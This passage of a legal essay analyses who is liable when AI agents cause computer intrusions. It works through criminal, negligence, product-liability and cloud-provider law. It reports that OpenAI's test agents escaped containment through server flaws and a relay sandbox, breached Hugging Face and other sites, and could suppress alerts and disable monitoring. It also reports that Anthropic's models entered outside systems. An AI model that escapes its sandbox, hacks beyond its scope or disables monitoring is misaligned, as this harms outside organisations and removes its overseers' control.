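Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a briefing from the law firm Ballard Spahr, set out the offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that matter most for agents. Broadly, a person commits a crime by:

- intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information;
- intentionally accessing one without authorisation and recklessly causing damage;
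- knowingly sending a program or command in order to cause damage.

Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as "protected", and "damage" includes making data or a system unavailable. A lesser offence covers damage that was not even reckless, but it too requires intentional access.

| | Malicious operator | Careless operator | Developer who lost control of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without authorisation | Yes | Probably not, if the agent opened only public pages | Yes, in the Hugging Face case |
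| Intention to gain that access | Yes | No | No public evidence that any employee had it |
| Information obtained or damage caused | Usually | Perhaps an outage | Yes |

A malicious operator is still liable if they leave the details to the agent. US law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it themselves. Someone who tells an agent to find any company with a certain security flaw and copy its customer list intends the break-in, even if the agent picks the company.

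The retailer intended its price-checking agent to visit the competitor's site, but the competitor shows its prices to everyone. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) probably doesn't forbid collecting data from public pages. If the agent had found a leaked password and used it to read wholesale prices, the access would have been unauthorised, but the retailer would not have intended it unless it knew what the agent was doing.

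A malicious operator can therefore gain much by appearing merely careless. If the text of the task was lost with the sandbox, prosecutors would have to infer the operator's intent from evidence such as a false name, a relay host or an attempt to sell the stolen data.

### Why has nobody charged OpenAI?

Schneier, a security expert, asked in August 2026 when an operator or developer is liable for what an agent did, and compared the Hugging Face intrusion to the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Schneier describes it as another experiment that escaped from the lab. He also thinks the same attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

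The case for charging OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack seems weakest on intent. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* goes through the elements of the offense. The agents got into another company's production systems with stolen credentials, OpenAI has admitted that the agents obtained information, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire investigators. According to the post, the act must also be intentional, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* objects that no human at OpenAI intended the hack.

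Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this, arguing that a company may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it disables a model's safeguards, sets it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside. But the offence they cite covers reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional. OpenAI may have been reckless about whether its agents would get out, but the Act doesn't make reckless access a crime.

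Morris argued that he had not meant to cause any damage. An appeals court still upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the worm to get into other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had meant to keep its agents off the internet. A reader of Schneier's post made much the same point and added that this seems to be a gap in the Act. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a car owner sue Porsche over a remote update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche had sent the update deliberately.

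Prosecutors could argue instead that OpenAI did intend hacking, since it told the agents to hack, and that the agents hit the wrong target. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from the intended target to the actual one, for example when someone shoots at one person and kills another. But OpenAI was entitled to attack its own practice machines, so it had no unlawful intent to transfer.

Above the Law, a legal news site, finds few signs of criminal recklessness in OpenAI's test, because removing a model's safeguards is the industry's standard way to measure its hacking ability and OpenAI had tried to contain the model. The site compares the test to a crash test with the brakes removed. But it also says that excusing the harm because a robot did it is not a satisfying answer.

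The defence would be much weaker if employees had watched agents break into another company and let them continue. The responders who let a test continue on 27 June knew that agents were misusing OpenAI's own network, which is different from knowing about an attack on another company.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about a month before the intrusion. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but it can't change what counts as illegal. The FBI declined to comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and federal prosecutors had announced no charges by early December. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

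### The investigations and lawsuits so far

State officials have mostly turned to laws that don't require an intentional break-in. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and has called its leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

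California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the other targets: the software library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation, a German website and Australian government sites.

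Bonta wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants' fines would total only $400,000. But California courts can count one violation for each person a company misled, which could make the total far larger. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Singling out OpenAI may be unfair, but the reply also suggests that the company could have foreseen the problem.

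A private suit tests the hacking laws more directly. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that it broke California's computer-crime law. That law covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes one "to be accessed", which fits a company working through agents better than the federal wording does. To show that OpenAI acted knowingly, LASST still has to prove what people at the company knew. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST quotes the agents' reasoning, in which some described their conduct as out of scope and unethical, but that reasoning only shows what the model wrote.

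LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may be enough. LASST's founder said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. LASST is seeking court orders and legal fees, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

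In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information under the EU AI Act, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

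Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies were testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems easier to claim for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit organisations in the EU, so the German website in California's list could matter. A fine would go to the EU's budget, so victims would still have to sue for compensation.

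### Did OpenAI have enough warning?

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody intended harm. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time.

OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings. They involve Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI's test machines used.

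| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did then |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used a flaw in the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network after taking over the server | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and advised that it could continue |
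| 5 July | Had crashed the server through heavy use | Responders found the takeover, took the server offline and cancelled credentials |
| 7 July | None, while tests were paused | OpenAI had blocked the known flaws, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July |

The agents also made a failed attempt on 8 May, and one tried a leaked Hugging Face credential on 13 May. These events are weaker evidence of foreseeability unless somebody at OpenAI noticed them at the time, because a court shouldn't judge what was foreseeable by what investigators reconstructed later.

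OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended". That could be a good defence to a criminal charge, but negligence doesn't require intent. OpenAI's better argument is that it responded within a day or two, and that the agents then escaped through a separate flaw that nobody had known about. A victim could reply that foreseeing the general kind of harm is usually enough. By 7 July, agents had used two different flaws in the same server, and they were working on a benchmark that rewards finding more.

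OpenAI also writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the message board. That probably won't help OpenAI much in a civil case, because US courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

American courts sometimes weigh a precaution by comparing its cost, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

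$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting until the tests were safe would have cost OpenAI $500,000, and that an escape would cost outsiders $5 million. If the chance of another escape looked like 20% on 7 July, the expected loss was $1 million and restarting was negligent. If it looked like 5%, the expected loss was $250,000 and restarting was reasonable. The outcome of the case would therefore depend on how likely another escape looked to people who knew what OpenAI knew.

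Bonta says that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says in its report that its own alarm came first, on 19 July. Either way, agents had been outside for 11 days without OpenAI noticing, so a victim could argue that poor monitoring was a separate failure.

Anthropic's case is different. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts and found that its models had got into the production systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Cohen and colleagues explain that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The harm did not depend on a new software flaw, so a victim could blame the misconfiguration itself.

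Proving carelessness doesn't guarantee compensation. US courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's highest court rejected claims from businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby, since the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that altered servers count as damaged property. OpenAI might answer that Hugging Face shares the blame because its servers ran commands hidden in uploaded data.

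The competitor whose website went down has mainly lost sales, but it may have a better claim than negligence. Under an old rule called trespass to chattels, a person who deliberately interferes with someone else's property is liable if the interference impairs it. The auction site eBay used this rule in 2000 to stop a price-comparison company whose software visited its site about 100,000 times a day. The operator must intend the visits but need not intend the harm, so the rule can apply to a careless operator.

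### Can a company blame the agent?

The rule that employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work doesn't fit AI agents well, because software can't be an employee or a legal representative. American legal doctrine treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, when it made Air Canada pay for its website chatbot's wrong advice about fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot itself was responsible.

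California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under it, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on this section to answer the objection that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

The section removes one defense but doesn't create a new right to sue. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. The section also doesn't treat the agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, so it doesn't settle the dispute over "knowingly" in LASST's case. It applies to claims by an injured plaintiff and doesn't relieve prosecutors of any need to prove intent.

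In the price-checking job, the retailer used the agent, the freelancer built it, and the model vendor developed the model. AB 316 could stop all three from blaming the agent, but each could still blame the other two. The retailer might say that it left the request rate to the freelancer, while the freelancer might say that the retailer demanded fresh prices every minute. The competitor would need their messages or the agent's settings to find out who was right. (Whether it could also sue the company that rented out the machine is a separate question.)

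If hidden instructions in a web page take over an agent, the operator can blame whoever wrote the page, but a court may still find that the operator should have limited what the agent could do after reading pages written by strangers.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues that talk of AI going "rogue" is self-serving hype that steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Calling an AI "rogue" can also distract from ordinary decisions that people made, such as restarting the tests on 7 July.

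### Could a hacked company use product liability law?

Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm. The victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

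A company hacked by an agent cannot claim compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, because Article 5 gives that right only to natural persons (human beings). Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. An individual who lost family photographs because a defective agent wiped a storage account might have a claim. The company that ran the storage would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract instead.

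The Directive would also have been a poor fit for the July intrusion. The agents mostly copied data rather than destroying it. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, and the model behind most of the attack had never been on the market. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI used it only internally.

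If weak security makes a company's software defective, and an agent exploits the weakness and destroys a consumer's data, the consumer can sue the company. Article 13 doesn't let the company pay less on the grounds that a third party contributed to the harm. The company could try to recover the money from the agent's operator, but only if someone has identified the operator.

US product liability has similar limits. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, and they generally don't allow product claims for purely financial losses. It is also hard to treat a model as a product the developer has sold if the developer uses it only in its own tests.

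In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty caused what the AI did. It would have covered claims by companies as well as individuals, so it might have helped a business like Hugging Face. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

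### Proving a case without the logs

A claimant in a US civil case normally has to show that each element is more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose the competitor is 80% sure of four things: the retailer's agent sent the requests, the requests crashed the site, the agent had no speed limit, and a reasonable operator would have set one. If these are independent, the chance that all four are true is

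$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

The competitor could still win, because juries usually decide the elements one at a time and the probability of each is well above 50%. But if the agent's settings are lost and the competitor can show only a 40% chance that the agent had no speed limit, the claim fails however strong the other elements are. A missing log often weakens a claim in this way, because it removes most of the evidence on one element without affecting the others.

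**Disclosure orders.** Once a US lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. But the claimant must first describe a plausible case, which is difficult if only the defendant knows what its agent did. Even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get documents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

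**Presumptions.** The EU's new Directive gives the people it covers more help with proof. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

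Under US negligence law, a jury may infer that a defendant was careless if the defendant controlled whatever caused an accident and such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness. This rule might help plaintiffs when an agent escapes from a test environment, because the developer controls that environment. OpenAI's 80 incidents make further escapes easier to foresee, but they also let a developer argue that escapes happen even to careful companies.

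**Sanctions for lost evidence.** Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved because it expected a lawsuit. If the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve the records and nobody can replace them, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

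These sanctions rarely apply to the routine deletion of a short-lived machine, because the deletion usually happens before anyone has complained. In the price-checking job, once the competitor sends a letter, the freelancer should save the remaining records and stop any automatic deletion of relevant ones. An early letter is therefore worth sending even if the victim isn't sure it has found the right company.

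OpenAI must have expected legal claims by 20 July. Its responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, which is sensible when an intruder may still be inside, but a claimant would want to know whether they copied the disks first. Blame would be harder to assign if an agent destroyed the evidence. According to Boone, Bonta points to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A rule based on a party's intent fits such a case badly, because the company might have wanted to keep every record that its agent deleted.

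The rules also give operators a reason to keep very few records. A company may have to hand over a damaging log it saved, but it has destroyed no evidence if it never created the log. Cohen and colleagues, however, advise developers to record each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. Such a record can defeat an accusation of recklessness, though it would help the victim if the decision was a bad one.

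A court could go further and presume that an operator was careless if it kept no record of its agent's instructions and actions. This would remove the advantage of not keeping records. But it would be harsh on a student who didn't know about the duty to keep them, and it wouldn't help a victim who doesn't know whom to sue.

### Fault, strict liability or compulsory insurance?

Under negligence law, an operator is liable only if it was careless, which gives operators a reason to limit how fast their agents act and to monitor them. The main objection is that the victim has to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's system, often without the logs. Courts also have little experience judging what a reasonable operator does, and industry practice may not be a good guide.

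Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm its agent causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. US law already applies strict liability to some activities, such as blasting with explosives. The European Parliament proposed it for high-risk AI systems in 2020, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The victim would still need to show that OpenAI's agents did the damage, but would no longer need to show why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

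But strict liability gives companies more reason to stay unidentified. Under a fault-based rule, a careful company that finds its agent's traces in a victim's files can admit that the agent was there and still argue that the company did nothing wrong. Under strict liability, that admission establishes most of what the victim has to prove. If a company that stays silent has a one-in-four chance of being found out, silence costs it less on average than admission unless the extra penalty for concealment is at least three times the damages. Strict liability would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with heavy penalties for concealment, and even these would have little effect on a malicious operator who is already hiding.

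A third proposal is to make operators buy liability insurance, as drivers must. The European Parliament wanted this for high-risk AI. Insurance would matter most when the operator is a freelancer who could not pay for a long outage at a large company. Insurers might also require logs and spending limits before covering an agent, which would enforce precautions that regulators don't have time to check.

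Insurers have little experience with AI agents to base prices on. Car accidents are mostly separate events, but one flaw in a popular model could make thousands of customers' agents misbehave on the same day, leaving insurers with all the claims at once. Insurers might charge more than small operators can afford, or exclude the accidents that victims most need covered. Policies also generally exclude harm that the customer caused on purpose, and a malicious operator wouldn't buy insurance anyway.

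British motor insurers pay into a fund that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay a victim even if nobody found the operator. However, the money would come from operators who had bought insurance and identified themselves, and the person who caused the harm would pay nothing.

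## When is the cloud provider liable for a customer's agent?

A US cloud provider that rents out machines on ordinary terms is rarely liable for what a customer's agent does with them, even if victims have complained. It faces a much higher risk of liability if it encouraged the misuse or gave the customer special help. EU law protects a provider until it learns of specific illegal activity, and after that only if it acts quickly.

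A victim who can't identify the operator can usually identify the provider within minutes. The provider is also more likely than a freelancer to be able to pay damages, and it can stop the attack by shutting down the machine or closing the account. Record companies sued Cox, an American internet provider, for much the same reasons. They sometimes sued the people who shared their songs online, but there were too many for the lawsuits to make much difference.

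A US victim can argue that the provider aided and abetted the attack, which is a form of secondary liability (liability for someone else's wrong). Under a widely used test from a 1983 case, the victim must show that the customer committed a wrong, that the provider was generally aware of its role in illegal activity, and that the provider knowingly gave substantial assistance. The defendant in that case had kept a burglar's accounts for years, and the court held her liable for a killing he committed during a burglary.

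The victim can also sue the provider for its own negligence. But US law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, and renting out a computer probably doesn't create such a duty by itself.

### Twitter and the Istanbul attack

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism law that covers aiding and abetting. The family argued that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their services for years.

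The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but found that they had not knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself. To be liable, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in the wrong so as to help it succeed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* attributes the result chiefly to ISIS getting the same off-the-shelf service as any other user. The justices compared the companies to phone companies, which don't normally aid and abet the drug deals that customers arrange by phone.

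Courts use six factors to judge whether assistance was substantial. The last column applies them to a provider whose customer's agent breaks into a company.

| Factor | In the Twitter case | For a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | A terrorist attack | A break-in |
| Amount of assistance | Posting and recommendations, with no claim that the attacker planned the attack there | The machine that carried out the break-in |
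| Presence at the time | None | Its hardware was in use, usually without its staff knowing how |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | The same as with a billion other users | Usually the same as with other customers |
| State of mind | Knew ISIS used the services, but did not mean to help | Depends on the complaints it received |
| Duration | Several years | Twelve minutes for one sandbox, perhaps months for an account |

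A rented machine is much closer to the harm than a Twitter account was in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, so a cloud provider can't argue as strongly that it was too remote to be liable. It can still argue that it treated the customer like any other. But the justices left room for claims against a company that provides routine services "in an unusual way", and cited a 1943 case about a distributor that mailed far more morphine than normal to an illegal operation. A cloud provider might fall into this category if it gave a customer a new IP address every time victims blocked the old one.

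The decision interprets an antiterrorism law, but it relies on general principles that courts are likely to consult in hacking cases. State courts don't have to follow it when they apply their own negligence and aiding-and-abetting rules. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* notes that Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects". The justices left open whether a provider might sometimes have a duty to cut off a customer, though the family had not identified such a duty. Lower courts are still hearing claims that platforms should have removed users' posts, according to Brookings' *The long reach of Taamneh*. Many of those cases involve Section 230, a law that shields online services from many claims about what their users publish. Section 230 is a poor defense in a break-in case, because the victim isn't complaining about anything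 published.

### Cox and its 163,148 notices

Over about two years, a company working for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices about IP addresses from which people had shared music illegally. Cox sent warnings, suspended some customers, and considered ending a customer's service after 13 notices. The labels pointed out that Cox had ended service for only 32 customers over infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands who hadn't paid. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court set aside the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

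The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that finding too, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it isn't enough. Ochoa (2026) observes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, which required only knowledge and a material contribution.

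An ordinary sandbox has many lawful uses, so this rule would protect any cloud provider that didn't promote its machines for crime. But it is a copyright rule, and the victim of a hack would normally sue under state law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the decision may rule out claims for aiding and abetting. That would be a large change in copyright law but would not directly affect a hacking case.

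Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted to keep aiding-and-abetting liability available. Her opinion is the better guide to a hacking case. She would let a court infer intent when a defendant is substantially certain that its help will lead to a wrong and helps anyway. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody may be liable for the shooting. Cox did not know enough to meet this standard, because each notice identified a connection but not the person in the house or dormitory who had used it. Cox knew even less about connections it sold to smaller internet companies, which had thousands of customers of their own.

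A cloud provider often knows more than Cox did. Its logs can show that one account created every machine named in a dozen complaints, and an identity check may provide the customer's name. The records that help investigators also help prove that the provider knew whom it was serving, so a provider that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep fewer of them. When a large provider sells through resellers, the reseller is more likely to have this knowledge, but the large provider is more likely to be able to pay damages.

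### What counts as notice in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services of all sizes since February 2024. Article 6 exempts a hosting service from liability for information it stores for a customer if it doesn't know of illegal activity or content. For damages claims, the service must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it, but the Act sets no specific deadline.

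Under Article 16, a provider counts as knowing about illegal material if it receives a notice from which a diligent provider could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The sender should explain why the material is illegal, say exactly where it is, give a name and email address, and confirm that they are complaining in good faith. A useful notice about a short-lived machine would need the network address, the port, and the time with its time zone. A notice that only said "Your network is attacking us" would probably not be enough. Even a notice with all these details could still mislead the provider if the victim's clock was 90 seconds fast.

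A provider that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the victim still has to prove a claim under national law. Article 8 stops governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers. Under Article 7, a provider doesn't lose the exemption just because it looks for illegal activity voluntarily and in good faith, so European providers have less reason than American ones to avoid finding out about it.

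The exemption may not fit an agent's sandbox well. The Act's introductory text mentions cloud computing as a possible hosting service, but Article 6 covers stored information. Stolen files on a rented disk clearly qualify, but break-in attempts from a machine that stores almost nothing are harder to classify.

### Four versions of one attack

Suppose an agent on rented instances breaks into a clinic's network and copies patient records. If nobody had warned the provider, it is almost certainly not liable in the US or the EU, because it didn't know that this customer was misusing its machines, though it may know that some customers do. To hold the provider liable, the clinic would need evidence that the provider itself had done something wrong, such as leaving a flaw that let one customer take over another's machine.

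If the clinic sends a precise report and the provider ignores it for two days, the provider's liability depends more on where the case is heard. A US court would probably see the same inaction as in the Twitter case, and the clinic would have to show that the provider had a duty to respond. In the EU, the provider would probably have lost any exemption, because two days is a long time to let a known break-in continue.

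The clinic would also have to show what harm the delay caused. If the agent copied 10,000 records before the report and 3,000 in the two days after it, the delay could have caused only the loss of the 3,000. If each sandbox lasted twelve minutes, the one named in the report would be gone before anybody read it, but closing the account might have prevented the next one.

Twenty accurate reports about the same account over two months make a stronger case for liability. Under Sotomayor's approach, a US court might infer that the provider meant to help, especially if employees had written that they were keeping the customer for the revenue. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Akanoc, which rented servers and internet addresses to sellers of fake Louis Vuitton goods. Louis Vuitton had sent it at least 18 notices. The copyright part of that decision looks doubtful after the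 Cox ruling. But the Cox ruling did not address the separate test used in the trademark part, under which a supplier is liable if it keeps serving someone it knows is infringing.

The number of reports isn't decisive, though. Twenty reports might all come from one mistaken sender, or an intruder might have taken over the account. If the account was hijacked, the provider should cancel the stolen key and tell the account holder, because closing the account would punish another victim.

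Providers that advertise their indifference to complaints, known as bulletproof hosts, face the greatest risk of liability. In 2023 US prosecutors charged the alleged operator of LolekHosted, which had promised "100% privacy hosting", with computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering offences. They alleged that he accepted false names, kept no logs of customers' server addresses, changed those addresses often, ignored complaints and warned customers about police inquiries. Those practices go well beyond inaction. A promise of privacy alone shouldn't count as encouraging crime, since hospitals and journalists want privacy too.

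Governments can also sanction a host without a trial, which freezes its assets and forbids people to deal with it. The US, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned two Russian hosts in 2025, Zservers in February and Media Land in November, for serving ransomware groups such as LockBit. The US sanctioned another, Aeza, in July, and in November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British-registered company that it accused Aeza of using to get around the July sanctions. Sanctions can disrupt a host, but they don't compensate victims or establish that the host would be liable in court.

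Even a bulletproof host can be hard to convict of helping with particular crimes. In 2021 a German court convicted eight people who ran the CyberBunker data centre of taking part in a criminal organisation. It did not convict them of aiding their customers' offences, because prosecutors had not proved that the eight knew about the specific crimes.

### Modal and its customer

Modal did not advertise any such indifference. One of the cloud company's customers had left a sandbox open, and OpenAI's agents used it as a relay host. Modal says the agents never got outside that customer's container and affected no other customer's work. Its sandboxes require a login unless the customer chooses otherwise, and customers can limit who connects to a sandbox and what it can contact. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Jingxuan He, one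 of the researchers behind the CyberGym benchmark, blamed whoever had set up the application, though he did not know who that was.

A sensible division would make the provider responsible for keeping customers' machines separate, setting safe defaults, offering controls that work and answering complaints. The customer would be responsible for using those controls on anything it opens to the public. If Modal's account is right, Modal met its responsibilities before the attack, and Hugging Face would have a stronger claim against the customer than against Modal. The customer could easily have foreseen that strangers would misuse an application that ran anyone's code. The answer could change if Hugging Face had reported the sandbox on 11 July and Modal had left it running until 13 July, because the case would then resemble the clinic's ignored report.

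Modal's terms let it suspend a customer when this is "reasonably necessary" to enforce its rights and the customer's obligations, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. That right does not oblige Modal to protect outsiders, and Hugging Face can enforce little in a contract between Modal and its customer. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* advises companies to ask whether their cloud contracts require notice when an incident that began elsewhere on a shared platform reaches them. A notice requirement would help a provider's other customers more than a victim with no contract.

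### Should careful providers get a safe harbour?

Lawmakers could offer providers a safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits over a customer's agent if they verified customers, kept logs and responded promptly to complaints. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 similarly protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". In 2023 the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy proposed holding software makers liable for insecure products while protecting those that followed good practice.

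A safe harbour does little for companies that already face almost no liability. Sotomayor argued that the Cox ruling made the 1998 protection obsolete, because a provider could now ignore complaints without much risk. The majority answered that the 1998 law only created defences and never made providers liable. Congress would therefore have to pair a safe harbour for cloud providers with a new duty, such as answering precise abuse reports. The EU's hosting exemption is already a safe harbour, so making it conditional on identity checks and logs would take protection away from some providers that now have it.

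New liability could also encourage providers to watch their customers more closely and suspend them on weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending an innocent customer costs a provider $200 in lost profit, while ignoring a correct complaint costs it $5,000 in expected damages. If *p* is the chance that the complaint is correct, suspension is cheaper when

$$5000\,p > 200\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.04$$

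The provider would save money by suspending a customer who was 95% likely to be innocent. If it also had to pay $2,000 to each customer it wrongly suspended, suspension would save money only when the customer was at least about 31% likely to be guilty. The justices in the Twitter case had a related worry that a broad rule would make communications companies liable for any wrongdoing they knew about and failed to stop.

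A safe harbour could reduce this problem if it rewarded providers for taking smaller steps before closing an account. The provider could block the attack traffic, save the machine's memory and logs, and ask the customer for an explanation. Cox used a similar sequence of warnings and suspensions, but waiting for 13 notices would be far too slow for an agent that finishes in hours. A small reseller with nobody on duty at night would need automatic blocking and a quick way for customers to appeal.

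Of the three conditions, prompt response limits the harm most, and logging is cheap and helps victims trace the account. Identity checks cost more and don't help when somebody hijacks an account, so it would make sense to require them only for riskier customers. A provider should also lose the protection if it knowingly helps an attacker. Otherwise a bulletproof host could meet all three conditions and stay protected while moving the same customer to a new address after each complaint.

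## What do identity checks and stored logs cost in privacy?

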